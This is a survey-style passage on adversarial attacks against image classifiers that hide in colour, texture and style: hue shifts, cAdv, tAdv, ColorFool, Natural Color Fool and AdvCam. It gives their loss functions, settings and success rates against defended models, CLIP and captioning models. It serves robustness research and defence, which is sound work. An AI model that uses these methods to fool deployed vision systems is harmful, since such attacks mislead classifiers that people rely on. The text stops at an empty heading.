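# Adversarial Attacks That Hide in Image Style, and Detection by Style Changes

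## Image style and the limits of pixel-distance bounds

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that labels what a picture shows, such as "stop sign" or "panda". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while people still see the right answer. Most research has studied faint noise, which consists of changes to many pixels that stay below a fixed size. A style attack instead changes an image's colours, textures or other surface appearance, often greatly, while leaving the depicted object recognisable. Defences against faint noise offer no guarantee against style attacks. Defenders can also use style changes. One proposed method detects adversarial inputs by regenerating an image with changes in appearance and checking whether the predicted label stays the same, though its designers tested it on faint-noise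 attacks and not on style attacks.

### Classifiers, attackers and norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function $F$ that turns this list $x$ into one number per class. These outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest output.

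Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show how easily this prediction fails. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises their findings. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image also often fooled several classifiers with different architectures or training data.

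A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and may do. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model under attack, called the victim model. A black-box attacker can see at most its outputs. Black-box attackers often build their images on a surrogate model they can inspect and rely on those images fooling the victim too. Researchers measure attacks by their success rate, the share of attempted images that the victim model misclassifies as the attacker intends.

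What the attacker may do is the part that matters most for style. In a norm-bounded attack the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with true label $y$ must satisfy

$$\arg\max_i F(x+\delta)_i \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_j |\delta_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The first condition is that the predicted label is wrong. The second limits the size of the change to a budget $\varepsilon$, and $p$ determines how that size is measured. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker can change every pixel slightly and stay within the budget. The $L_0$ measure counts the pixels that differ.

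*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the usual budgets. It allows an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255 or an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 pixel images, and an $L_\infty$ distance of 4/255 for ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because computers store images as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 4/255 means four steps of brightness.

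Two standard attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W). PGD repeatedly shifts every pixel value in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats it as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. C&W looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier output the attacker's target label. It minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\,g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs that label, and the constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against reaching the target.

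PGD also drives the best-known defence. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, the trainer looks for model parameters $\theta$ that keep the error $L$ low on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes, such as all those with $L_\infty$ size up to 8/255. If the inner maximum is small for some image, then no change in $S$ can fool the classifier on it. In practice PGD only estimates that maximum, so the guarantee is only as reliable as its search. Accuracy is modest even against changes inside $S$. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against a white-box PGD attacker, and the top entry on the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues print, from 2021, keeps 66.56%. The formula gives no guarantee for changes outside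 $S$.

### A colour shift that breaks the budget

A small change in style can put an image outside a pixel-distance bound. Suppose a photograph of a bus is 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. Adding 30/255 to every value in its blue channel, without clipping any, gives the picture a blue cast, but people would still recognize the bus.

The largest change to any value is 30/255, or 0.118, which is seven and a half times the ImageNet budget of 4/255. The shift touches 224 × 224 = 50,176 values by the same amount, so the $L_2$ distance is

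$$\sqrt{50{,}176 \times 0.1176^2} = 224 \times 0.1176 \approx 26.$$

Comparing 26 with the usual $L_2$ budget of 0.5 exaggerates the gap, because that budget is for the much smaller CIFAR images and $L_2$ distance grows with the number of pixels. On a 32 by 32 image, the same blue cast has an $L_2$ distance of about 3.8, again seven and a half times the budget. For the large photograph, a fairer comparison is with the largest $L_2$ distance that the ImageNet $L_\infty$ budget allows. Changing all 150,528 values by the full 4/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 6.1, less than a quarter of that of the colour shift.

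A flat blue cast may not fool any classifier, but an attacker can search among changes of this size for a recolouring that does. Norm-bounded training does not protect against such changes.

Pixel distance also fails in the other direction. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a barely noticeable rotation or shift of an image produces a large $L_p$ distance, while removing a few important edges can change what people see but produce only a small distance. The researchers who set the pixel-distance budgets acknowledged such limits. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, Mądry and colleagues left fuller notions of similarity to future research, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small $L_p$ changes "necessary but not sufficient".

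Researchers seem to keep the bound mostly because it is convenient. If every permitted change is tiny, the altered image has the same true label as the original, and nobody has to ask a person to label it. The set of permitted changes is also easy to write down and to search. These are good reasons to use the bound in laboratory work, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that, as a model of security, this work had drifted away from any real attacker. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past software that compares video with the copyrighted broadcast. Such streamers exist, and they make large, obvious changes, such as cropping the video or pointing a camera at a television screen, which the audience tolerates because it wants to watch the fight.

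Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. Under the strictest rule, a person comparing the altered image with the original must see no difference. A looser rule requires only that the content survive, so a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Other rules range from allowing any input that looks real to setting no constraint at all. Style attacks fit the content-preserving rule, and where a human might be watching, their designers usually want the image to look real as well. The $L_p$ budget corresponds to neither preserving content nor looking real.

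### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Attacks without a pixel bound have been called "unrestricted" since 2018, when Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders submit a model that must label images "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers get the code and the trained model and may submit any image. They win if a panel of human judges unanimously agrees that an image shows one of the two objects and the model confidently labels it as the other. A single such error breaks the defence. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. The large prize goes to the first model that survives 90 days. The contest needs human judges because, without a pixel bound, there is no labelled original close to the attack image from which to take the true label.

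Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, reached the same name independently, after calling their images "generative adversarial examples" in earlier drafts. They supplied the formal version. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give an image and $f(x)$ the label that the model gives it. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

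$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x\in\mathcal{O} : o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

A norm-bounded adversarial example must also lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of some correctly classified test image with the same human label, so norm-bounded examples are a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$. Song and colleagues dropped this restriction and used a generative model to create digits and faces from scratch. They had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority vote as the true label. Their attacks succeeded more than 84% of the time on all three datasets, against classifiers with adversarial training or certified robustness to small changes. These results don't contradict the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing images.

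This definition is still in use. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, repeat it, and list rotations, altered textures and wholly synthetic images among the things it admits. It is also loose, since it leaves open how an attacker would show that an altered picture passes as untouched. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attacks on human raters, tightened it. They start from an original image $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and from an altered version $x'$ made by a method that no $L_p$ limit on the pixels characterises. Then $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

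1. Preserved meaning: the label that people most often give $x'$ is the one they most often give $x$.
2. Attack success: the model gives $x'$ a different label from the one people give it.
3. Imperceptibility: when people rate how modified the images look, the average for altered images differs from the average for originals by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2.

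The third condition compares altered images with the collection they came from, not with an ideal photograph. ImageNet pictures are often old, coarse and badly lit, so an altered one may be too. The definition includes attacks that limit the change to an image's latent code, the list of numbers from which a generative model produces it, because a small change to that code can change the pixels a lot. It excludes images made from scratch, which have no original to compare with, even though Song and colleagues devised the term for such images.

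The imperceptibility condition is the hard one to meet. All six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues showed to raters failed it. In practice, researchers still call an attack unrestricted if its method has no pixel bound, whether or not its images would meet this condition.

### Content, style and the Gram matrix

An attack through style requires a way to describe style in numbers. The usual one comes from two papers by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* and *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. Both use VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer of the network applies a set of filters across the image, and the responses of one filter at every position form a channel. One channel may respond to vertical edges and another, deeper in the network, to something like fur.

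In this scheme, content is the channels themselves at a fairly deep layer. Gatys and colleagues reconstructed images from different layers to see what each one retained. Reconstructions from the early layers reproduced the original pixels almost perfectly. Those from the deep layers kept the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels, so content here means what an image shows and where.

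Style is what remains of the channels after one throws the "where" away. If $F_{ik}$ is the activity of channel $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

It is a table of how strongly a layer's channels are active together. A toy layer with two channels and four positions is enough to show how it behaves. Let the first channel read (1, 2, 3, 2) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0). The first channel paired with itself gives 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 18. The second with itself gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the two together give 0 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, so

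$$G=\begin{pmatrix}18 & 5\\ 5 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we shuffle the positions in both channels in the same way, so that they read (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 0, 0, 1), the sums contain the same products in a different order, and the entries are still 18, 5 and 2. The matrix therefore doesn't record where each feature was. But if only the second channel changes, to (1, 0, 0, 1), while the first stays at (1, 2, 3, 2), the shared entry drops from 5 to 3. So the matrix does record which features occur at the same spot, such as orange with stripes, and this is much of what people mean by a texture.

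Style transfer puts content and style together. The algorithm of Gatys and colleagues takes a photograph for its content and a painting for its style, begins with an image of random noise, and adjusts the pixels step by step to lower

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}.$$

The content term is the squared difference between the channels of the new image and those of the photograph at one deep layer. The style term sums the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the new image and the painting over five layers, from shallow to deep, weighted equally. With the ratio of content weight to style weight, $\alpha/\beta$, set to one thousandth, a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen came out in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with its houses still in place. With too much weight on style, the houses are no longer recognizable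 in the brushwork. Gatys and colleagues concede that content and style cannot be completely separated, and that usually no image matches both sources perfectly.

*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains why a summary as crude as the Gram matrix works. The paper treats the values of all channels at one position as a single sample, so each image yields a set of samples. Matching two images' Gram matrices is then equivalent to minimising a standard statistical distance between their sets of samples, the maximum mean discrepancy with a second-order polynomial kernel. On this reading, matching style means matching the distribution of features while ignoring their layout.

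The match is incomplete, though. *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017) showed that for a single channel over $n$ positions, $G/n=\mu^2+\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the channel's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Matching $G$ therefore fixes only the sum, not the two terms separately. A uniform grey of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and a pattern that is half black and half white both give one half, although they look different. In the toy layer above, a first channel with a value of 2.12 at every position would also give 18. Risser and colleagues attribute the drifting brightness and contrast in some synthetic textures to this ambiguity. A later alternative, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), sets each channel's mean and standard deviation directly.

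A finding by Gatys and colleagues suggests why changes of style might mislead a classifier. They computed Gram matrices for the ImageNet photographs, layer by layer, and trained a linear classifier to name the object from these alone. With the matrix from the last pooling layer, the correct class was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full VGG-19 network. The matrix discards the image's layout but retains nearly all the information this network needed to name the object. Changing style, in the Gram sense, may therefore alter information that the prediction depends on, at least in the deep layers. This is an inference from one older network, and it does not show that any given change of style will flip a label.

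Researchers still use the Gram matrix to describe texture. DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *GramStatTexNet*, compute it on a bank of simple filters with known orientation, scale and colour instead of a deep network's channels. Their textures are comparable in quality to those of the 2015 method but need only 28,929 numbers, about a thirtieth as many. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested how well Gram matrices agree with human perception. They took 5,640 texture images that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped" or "woven", computed their Gram matrices with twelve different networks, and had an algorithm group the images by similarity. The best grouping shared about 2.7 bits of information with people's categories, where a perfect match would have shared about 5.5. Some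 of the shortfall may come from the grouping algorithm, which had no labels to learn from. Even so, replacing the threat model's limit on pixel distance with a limit on Gram distance would give another rough proxy for what people see.

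## Recolouring and retexturing a whole image

### Shifting every colour together

The earliest of these attacks, from *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), shifts all the colours of a picture at once and keeps trying new shifts until the classifier makes a mistake. It needs no generative model or Gram matrix. The idea came from shape bias, people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. A person would still call a purple frog a frog, so a classifier should too.

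The method uses HSV, a colour space that describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the same colour as 0. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The attacker picks two numbers, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$, and changes every pixel in the same way:

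$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\text{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V.$$

Shifting the hue by one third of the colour wheel turns a red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into a green one with (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), while its HSV value stays at 0.8. Two of the three RGB channels change by 0.6, or 153/255, which is about nineteen times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255.

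The search is random and stops after 1,000 trials. It can shift hue by any amount from the start, but it widens the range of saturation shifts slowly from zero because very grey or very vivid pictures look unnatural. The attacker needs only the predicted label, so the attack works on black-box models.

The attack cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift was enough for more than 14% of the images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored only slightly higher, at 8.4%. Hosseini and Poovendran also trained a VGG16 on randomly shifted images. It kept 69.1% accuracy under attack, but they expected such a network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) later replaced the random search with gradient steps and extended adversarial training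 to combinations of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation.

An attacker who can adjust only two numbers has little control over which mistake the classifier makes. Targeted attacks on VGG16 succeeded 35.4% of the time with only ten classes to choose from. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020) reported a success rate of 1.2% on ImageNet and also found the pictures unrealistic. They proposed two attacks with far more freedom, cAdv for colour and tAdv for texture.

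### cAdv: colour hints

cAdv relies on a colourisation network, which turns a grey photograph into a coloured one. The network works in CIELAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness ($L$) and two for colour ($a$, from green to red, and $b$, from blue to yellow). Its inputs are the lightness channel $X_L$, some patches of suggested colour $X_{ab}$, known as hints, and a mask $M$ that marks where the hints are. The attacker leaves the lightness and the network alone and adjusts the hints and the mask by gradient descent:

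$$M^*,X_{ab}^*=\arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J_{adv}\big(F(C(X_L,X_{ab},M)),\,t\big).$$

Here $C$ is the colourisation network, $F$ is the victim model and $t$ is the target label. The cross-entropy loss $J_{adv}$ is small when $F$ is confident in $t$. Recolouring preserves edges and shapes because they are mostly in the lightness channel, and because the network has learned to keep colours smooth and within object outlines.

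Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the network's weights. This was easier to optimise but produced unrealistic colours. When they pushed a photograph of a car towards "tench", a fish, the grey road turned blue. Pictures pushed towards "golf cart" took on a green tint, and golf-cart photographs usually contain a lot of grass. Classifiers seem to associate certain colours with certain classes, even when those colours belong to the background.

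The starting hints determine which parts of the picture keep their colours. The colourisation network gives each pixel a probability for every possible colour, and the entropy is low when the probabilities concentrate on one colour. A road has low entropy because roads are nearly always grey, while an umbrella has high entropy because it could be any colour. The attacker groups the image's colours into eight clusters and takes hints of the true colours from the $k$ clusters with the lowest average entropy. Bhattad and colleagues settled on 50 hints and $k=4$. Using fewer clusters allowed bolder colours, which survived defences better but looked slightly less real. With 500 hints the results were often unrealistic, because the optimiser had to match the original colours in too many places while also fooling the classifier.

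### tAdv: borrowed texture

tAdv changes the pixels of the victim image $I_v$ directly, to give it the texture of another image $I_t$. Its loss joins a Gram-matrix term to the adversarial one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{(m,n)}\frac{1}{C_n^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\big(G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_v)-G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_t)\big)^2}{\text{std}\big(G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_v)\big)}+\beta\,J_{adv}(F(I_v),t).$$

The matrix $G^{m,n}$ differs slightly from that of Gatys and colleagues because it pairs channels of one VGG-19 layer, $m$, with channels of the next layer used, $n$, after enlarging layer $n$'s channels to the resolution of layer $m$. $C_n$ is the number of channels in layer $n$. Bhattad and colleagues found that these cross-layer matrices gave more natural pictures, and they added the division by the victim image's spread to stop the result from looking like a painting.

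The loss has no content term. The object stays recognisable because the search starts from the original photograph and takes only 14 steps, or at most three rounds of 14. A random image used as the texture source leaves clearly visible traces, and a random image of the target class leaves fainter ones. The best source was the target-class image closest to the victim image in a network's feature space, because matching its statistics requires the least change.

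Texture alone was sometimes enough to fool ResNet-50, another standard network. With $\alpha=250$ and the adversarial term switched off, 25% of the images reached the target class. An adversarial weight of 0.0001 raised this to 99.9%. For higher texture weights, the same table lists success above 95% with no adversarial term, but those figures are identical to the next row's, so they may be a copying error.

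### Results for cAdv and tAdv

Bhattad and colleagues used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and gave the attacker full access to the victim model. cAdv reached the target label on 99.8% of images for ResNet-50, 99.8% for DenseNet-121 and 100% for VGG-19. The rates for tAdv were 98.0%, 99.7% and 99.5%. Noise attacks do as well in this setting, but less well against a defence. After JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, 42.6% of cAdv images and 32.9% of tAdv images still fooled ResNet-50, compared with 11.5% for C&W. Of the images made on ResNet-50, 31.0% from cAdv and 34.8% from tAdv also fooled VGG-19, compared with 11.0% from C&W.

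Adversarial training made little difference to cAdv but weakened tAdv. The attacker made the images on ResNet-50 and the defended model was a ResNet-152, so the defended model's results need to be compared with those of an ordinary ResNet-152. cAdv fooled the ordinary network 14.1% of the time and the defended one 12.5%, while tAdv's rate fell from 10.9% to 2.1%. A plausible reason is that cAdv produces broad, smooth patches of colour, while tAdv's changes are fine-grained and so more like the noise used in training.

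Both attacks also work on a captioning model, which writes a sentence about a picture. The attacker minimises the total cross-entropy over the words of a chosen caption. The hard version of the task is to change one word of the caption and keep the rest. In one example from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the model captioned a picture of a banana on a table as "a dog sitting on top of a table". Bhattad and colleagues offered this as a proof of concept and showed individual examples.

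They also ran a user study with 598 online workers, who saw an altered picture beside its original for three seconds and then chose the more realistic one. A score of 50% would mean people could not tell them apart. Workers chose the altered picture 47.3% of the time for cAdv with $k=4$ and 43.3% for tAdv, but only 33.2% for a noise attack with its largest change relaxed to 0.347. cAdv's largest change averaged 0.448, so people tolerated large colour changes better than smaller amounts of noise. Scores also varied widely between classes. cAdv scored 65% in the "merganser" class (a duck) and 30% in the "photocopier" class, and C&W scores differed in a similar way, so people's taste in subjects affected the result. Later raters, in the study by Fazlija and colleagues, judged cAdv much more harshly.

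### ColorFool: limits on where colours may change

cAdv gets its sense of plausible colour from a network. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, wrote the rules by hand. A segmentation network, which labels each part of a picture, first finds four kinds of region where odd colours would catch the eye: people, vegetation, water and sky. People keep their colours exactly. Vegetation gets random shifts towards the green and yellow sides of the $a$ and $b$ channels, and water and sky get shifts towards green and blue. Everything else, such as walls and curtains, may take any colour. Lightness stays fixed throughout. The attacker starts with small shifts, enlarges them from trial to trial, and stops at the first wrong label.

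ColorFool images made from ImageNet photographs to attack ResNet-50 fooled that network 91.7% of the time. They also fooled ResNet-18 34.8% of the time and AlexNet, an older and weaker network, 59.2% of the time. Images made with the Basic Iterative Method, a noise attack closely related to PGD, fooled ResNet-18 12.3% of the time and AlexNet 8.7% of the time. When the attacker could query an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network directly, ColorFool fooled it on 99.9% of images.

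The plain hue and saturation shift transferred even better, at 54.0% to ResNet-18 and 76.9% to AlexNet. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to its large changes across the whole image, including the regions that ColorFool protects. But the protection seems to matter little, since in their tests a version of ColorFool without it transferred at 36.2% and 60.8%, barely more than the normal version. The size of the changes is a more likely reason, because ColorFool starts with small shifts while the older attack may move the hue anywhere on the colour wheel on its first trial.

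The evidence that ColorFool's images look natural is weak. It comes from NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality. On ImageNet, ColorFool's images scored 5.24, compared with 5.23 for untouched photographs and 4.80 for the hue and saturation shift. But the version without protected regions also scored 5.24, even though Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic.

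### Natural Color Fool: limits on which colours may appear

In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) thought that such rules restricted the attacker too much. Their method, NCF, can change the whole picture but takes the new colours from real photographs. They built a library from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with every region labelled, with 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region.

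To attack an image, NCF segments it, draws a distribution from the library for each kind of region present, and mixes these in proportion to area into one target distribution $H$. It then recolours the image in CIELAB with

$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top}=\Sigma_H.$$

The vectors $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the image and the target. The matrices $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ record how much the three channels vary, separately and together. $T$ is a 3 by 3 matrix that turns the image's pattern of variation into the target's. NCF uses a surrogate model to pick the most damaging of 50 random targets, then takes 15 gradient steps to adjust the entries of $T$, each by at most 0.2. It repeats this process ten times and keeps the best result.

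The search greatly increases the attack's success rate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the full attack succeeded on 83.8% of images, compared with 27.3% for random colours from the library. The success rates reported by Yuan and colleagues include errors the network already made on untouched images, which it got wrong 19.2% of the time, so most natural recolourings do not cause misclassification.

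NCF transferred much better than its predecessors. Of the images it made using ResNet-18, 72.1% fooled VGG-19, compared with 46.9% for the hue and saturation shift, 40.8% for cAdv and 27.8% for ColorFool. VGG-19 misclassified 11.4% of unaltered images. DeiT-S, a vision transformer with a quite different design, misclassified 32.8% of NCF's images and 9.2% of ColorFool's, compared with 5.8% of unaltered images.

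Yuan and colleagues also reported that some cleaning filters raised NCF's success, for example from 57.7% to 62.6% with JPEG compression on VGG-19. But JPEG raised the error on untouched images by about as much, from 11.4% to 17.4%, so the safer conclusion is that the filter failed to remove the attack. Converting the images to grey worked better, leaving NCF at 37.9%, ColorFool at 31.1% and cAdv at 27.8%, compared with an error of 26.7% on untouched grey images. cAdv adds little error after the conversion because it never alters lightness, whereas NCF does. However, converting images to grey more than doubles the ordinary error of a network trained on colour.

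### How the five methods compare

Yuan and colleagues describe the visible flaws that several of these attacks leave in images, and Fazlija and colleagues add what they saw when the target model was more robust.

| Method | What may change | What holds the meaning fixed | How it fails visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | Two numbers for the whole image | HSV value | Unnatural or greyish colours everywhere |
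| cAdv | Colour hints and their positions | Lightness, the colourisation network, true-colour hints | Odd patches of colour |
| tAdv | All pixels, towards another texture | Starting image, few steps, a similar texture source | Artefacts or a painted look |
| ColorFool | Colour by region | Lightness and rules for four kinds of region | Garish colours in unprotected regions |
| NCF | One colour mapping for the whole image | Colours from real scenes | A strong cast, such as red, over everything |

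NCF's failure follows from its formula, which recolours every pixel with a single matrix $T$. The library has separate colours for sky, grass and cars, but the sky may still receive a colour that isn't meant for skies.

### Retests from 2025 and 2026

Most of the original scores come from networks that are now old, and newer tests give mixed results. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The hue and saturation shift succeeded on 14.2% of images, cAdv on 30.8% and NCF on 92.2%. Training against noise thus seems to give some protection against the two older attacks, though the test used photographs that the model had classified with high confidence, which are harder to attack.

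NCF is no longer the strongest transfer attack. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, observed that colour attacks often trade some transfer for a natural look, and proposed an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, tested that attack alongside NCF and other transfer attacks on eleven undefended classifiers. It was the strongest of the transfer attacks, reducing the classifiers' average accuracy to 17.7%.

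Colour changes still defeat defences that target fine detail. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) protects CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on the assumption that adversarial changes are in an image's finer detail. With this defence, CLIP's accuracy was 57.3% against an adversarial patch in the corner of the picture, but 3.7% against an attack that bends the colour curves of the whole image.

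Methods that recolour the whole image at once still struggle to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) gave NCF full access to a vision transformer and a target label, and NCF succeeded on 0.9% of images. The hue and saturation shift had a similar rate on ImageNet, 1.2%, while cAdv was near-perfect on older networks. The comparison is rough because the attacked models differ, but adjusting nine matrix entries or two shifts probably gives an attacker too little control to steer a classifier towards one label in a thousand, whereas varying the colours across the image gives enough.

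## AdvCam: adversarial patterns in a chosen style

The colour attacks and tAdv can alter a whole photograph, which suits an attacker who uploads files. An attacker who wants to fool a camera can only change what is in front of it, such as a sign or a shirt. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents AdvCam, an attack designed for this situation. The attacker marks a region of a photograph and chooses a second image whose style the region should take on. An optimiser then searches for a pattern in that style that makes the classifier make a mistake. The region can be on the object itself or in the background behind it.

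### Four losses and a mask

The mask $M$ has the value 1 for pixels the attacker may change and 0 for all the others. After every optimisation step the attacker puts the original pixels back outside the region. If $\hat{x}$ is the optimiser's current image and $x$ the original photograph, the adversarial image is

$$x' = M\odot\hat{x} + (1-M)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Within the region there is no limit on how far a pixel may move. Only the loss restrains it:

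$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}.$$

The style loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ compares Gram matrices, as style transfer does. Let $\phi_l(x)$ stand for the channels at layer $l$ of a trained network, $G$ for their Gram matrix and $x^s$ for the style image. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\sum_{l\in S}\big\lVert G(\phi_l(x^s))-G(\phi_l(x'))\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The network that supplies these channels need not be the victim model. Any public network will do.

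The content loss compares the channels themselves, at a set $C$ of deeper layers, with those of the original photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\sum_{l\in C}\big\lVert \phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Duan and colleagues treat preserving the original content as optional. A patch of bare wall has no content worth preserving, but people must still be able to read the symbol on a traffic sign.

The smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

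$$\mathcal{L}_m=\sum_{i,j}\Big((x'_{i,j}-x'_{i+1,j})^2+(x'_{i,j}-x'_{i,j+1})^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A flat patch adds nothing to this sum, and each pixel in a checkerboard of 0s and 1s adds $\sqrt{2}$. The term therefore discourages fine speckle, which printers reproduce badly and distant cameras blur. The term only slightly changes how most pictures look.

The adversarial loss depends on the victim's probabilities. For a targeted attack with target label $t$, and for an untargeted attack on an image with true label $y$, it is

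$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=-\log p_t(x')\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv}=\log p_y(x').$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much fooling the classifier counts relative to looking right. Duan and colleagues keep every other setting fixed, start $\lambda$ at 1,000 and raise it towards 10,000 until the attack succeeds. The values are large because the style loss adds up squared differences over many matrix entries, while the adversarial loss is only a few units. If a classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.001, the adversarial loss is 6.9, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, moving from the first to the second lowers the total loss by about 6,800, so the style, content and smoothness losses can together rise by up to that much without increasing the total. With $\lambda$ at 10,000, they can rise by ten times as much.

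tAdv is a close relative, but it works best with a texture source that already resembles the victim image. AdvCam leaves most of the picture alone, so the attacker can ask for a style the object never had, such as rust or a cartoon logo. Whether that style makes sense on the object is the attacker's problem, and no term in the loss measures it.

### Region size and adversarial weight

For their digital experiments, Duan and colleagues trained two VGG-19 networks separately on ImageNet. They generated adversarial images using one network and used them to attack the other. This is an easy test of transfer, because the two networks have the same architecture and training data.

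They attacked 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images while varying $\lambda$ and the size of the region, and success rose with both. Untargeted attacks were much easier than targeted ones, as usual. The position of the region mattered less, since attacks could succeed with the pattern at the centre of the object or away from it.

An attacker can therefore succeed more often by enlarging the region or raising $\lambda$. However, a larger region leaves less of the original object visible, and a higher $\lambda$ lets the pattern drift from the style it is meant to imitate.

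### AdvCam, PGD and patches on 150 photographs

Duan and colleagues next compared AdvCam with two other attacks on 150 photographs from five ImageNet classes. These were PGD, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 (four times the usual ImageNet budget), and the adversarial patch, a conspicuous sticker-like disc. All three attacks were targeted, meaning that they tried to make the classifier predict a chosen label. The researchers outlined the main object in each photograph by hand. PGD and AdvCam could change that object, and the patch filled a circle inside it. AdvCam's style image was another photograph of the same class, so a backpack took on the look of a different backpack.

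PGD succeeded on 132 of the photographs, AdvCam on 122 and patches on 101. AdvCam is a little less reliable than noise of this strength, even though its pixel changes have no limit. Having to match a style evidently restricts the search a lot.

### Did people find the images natural?

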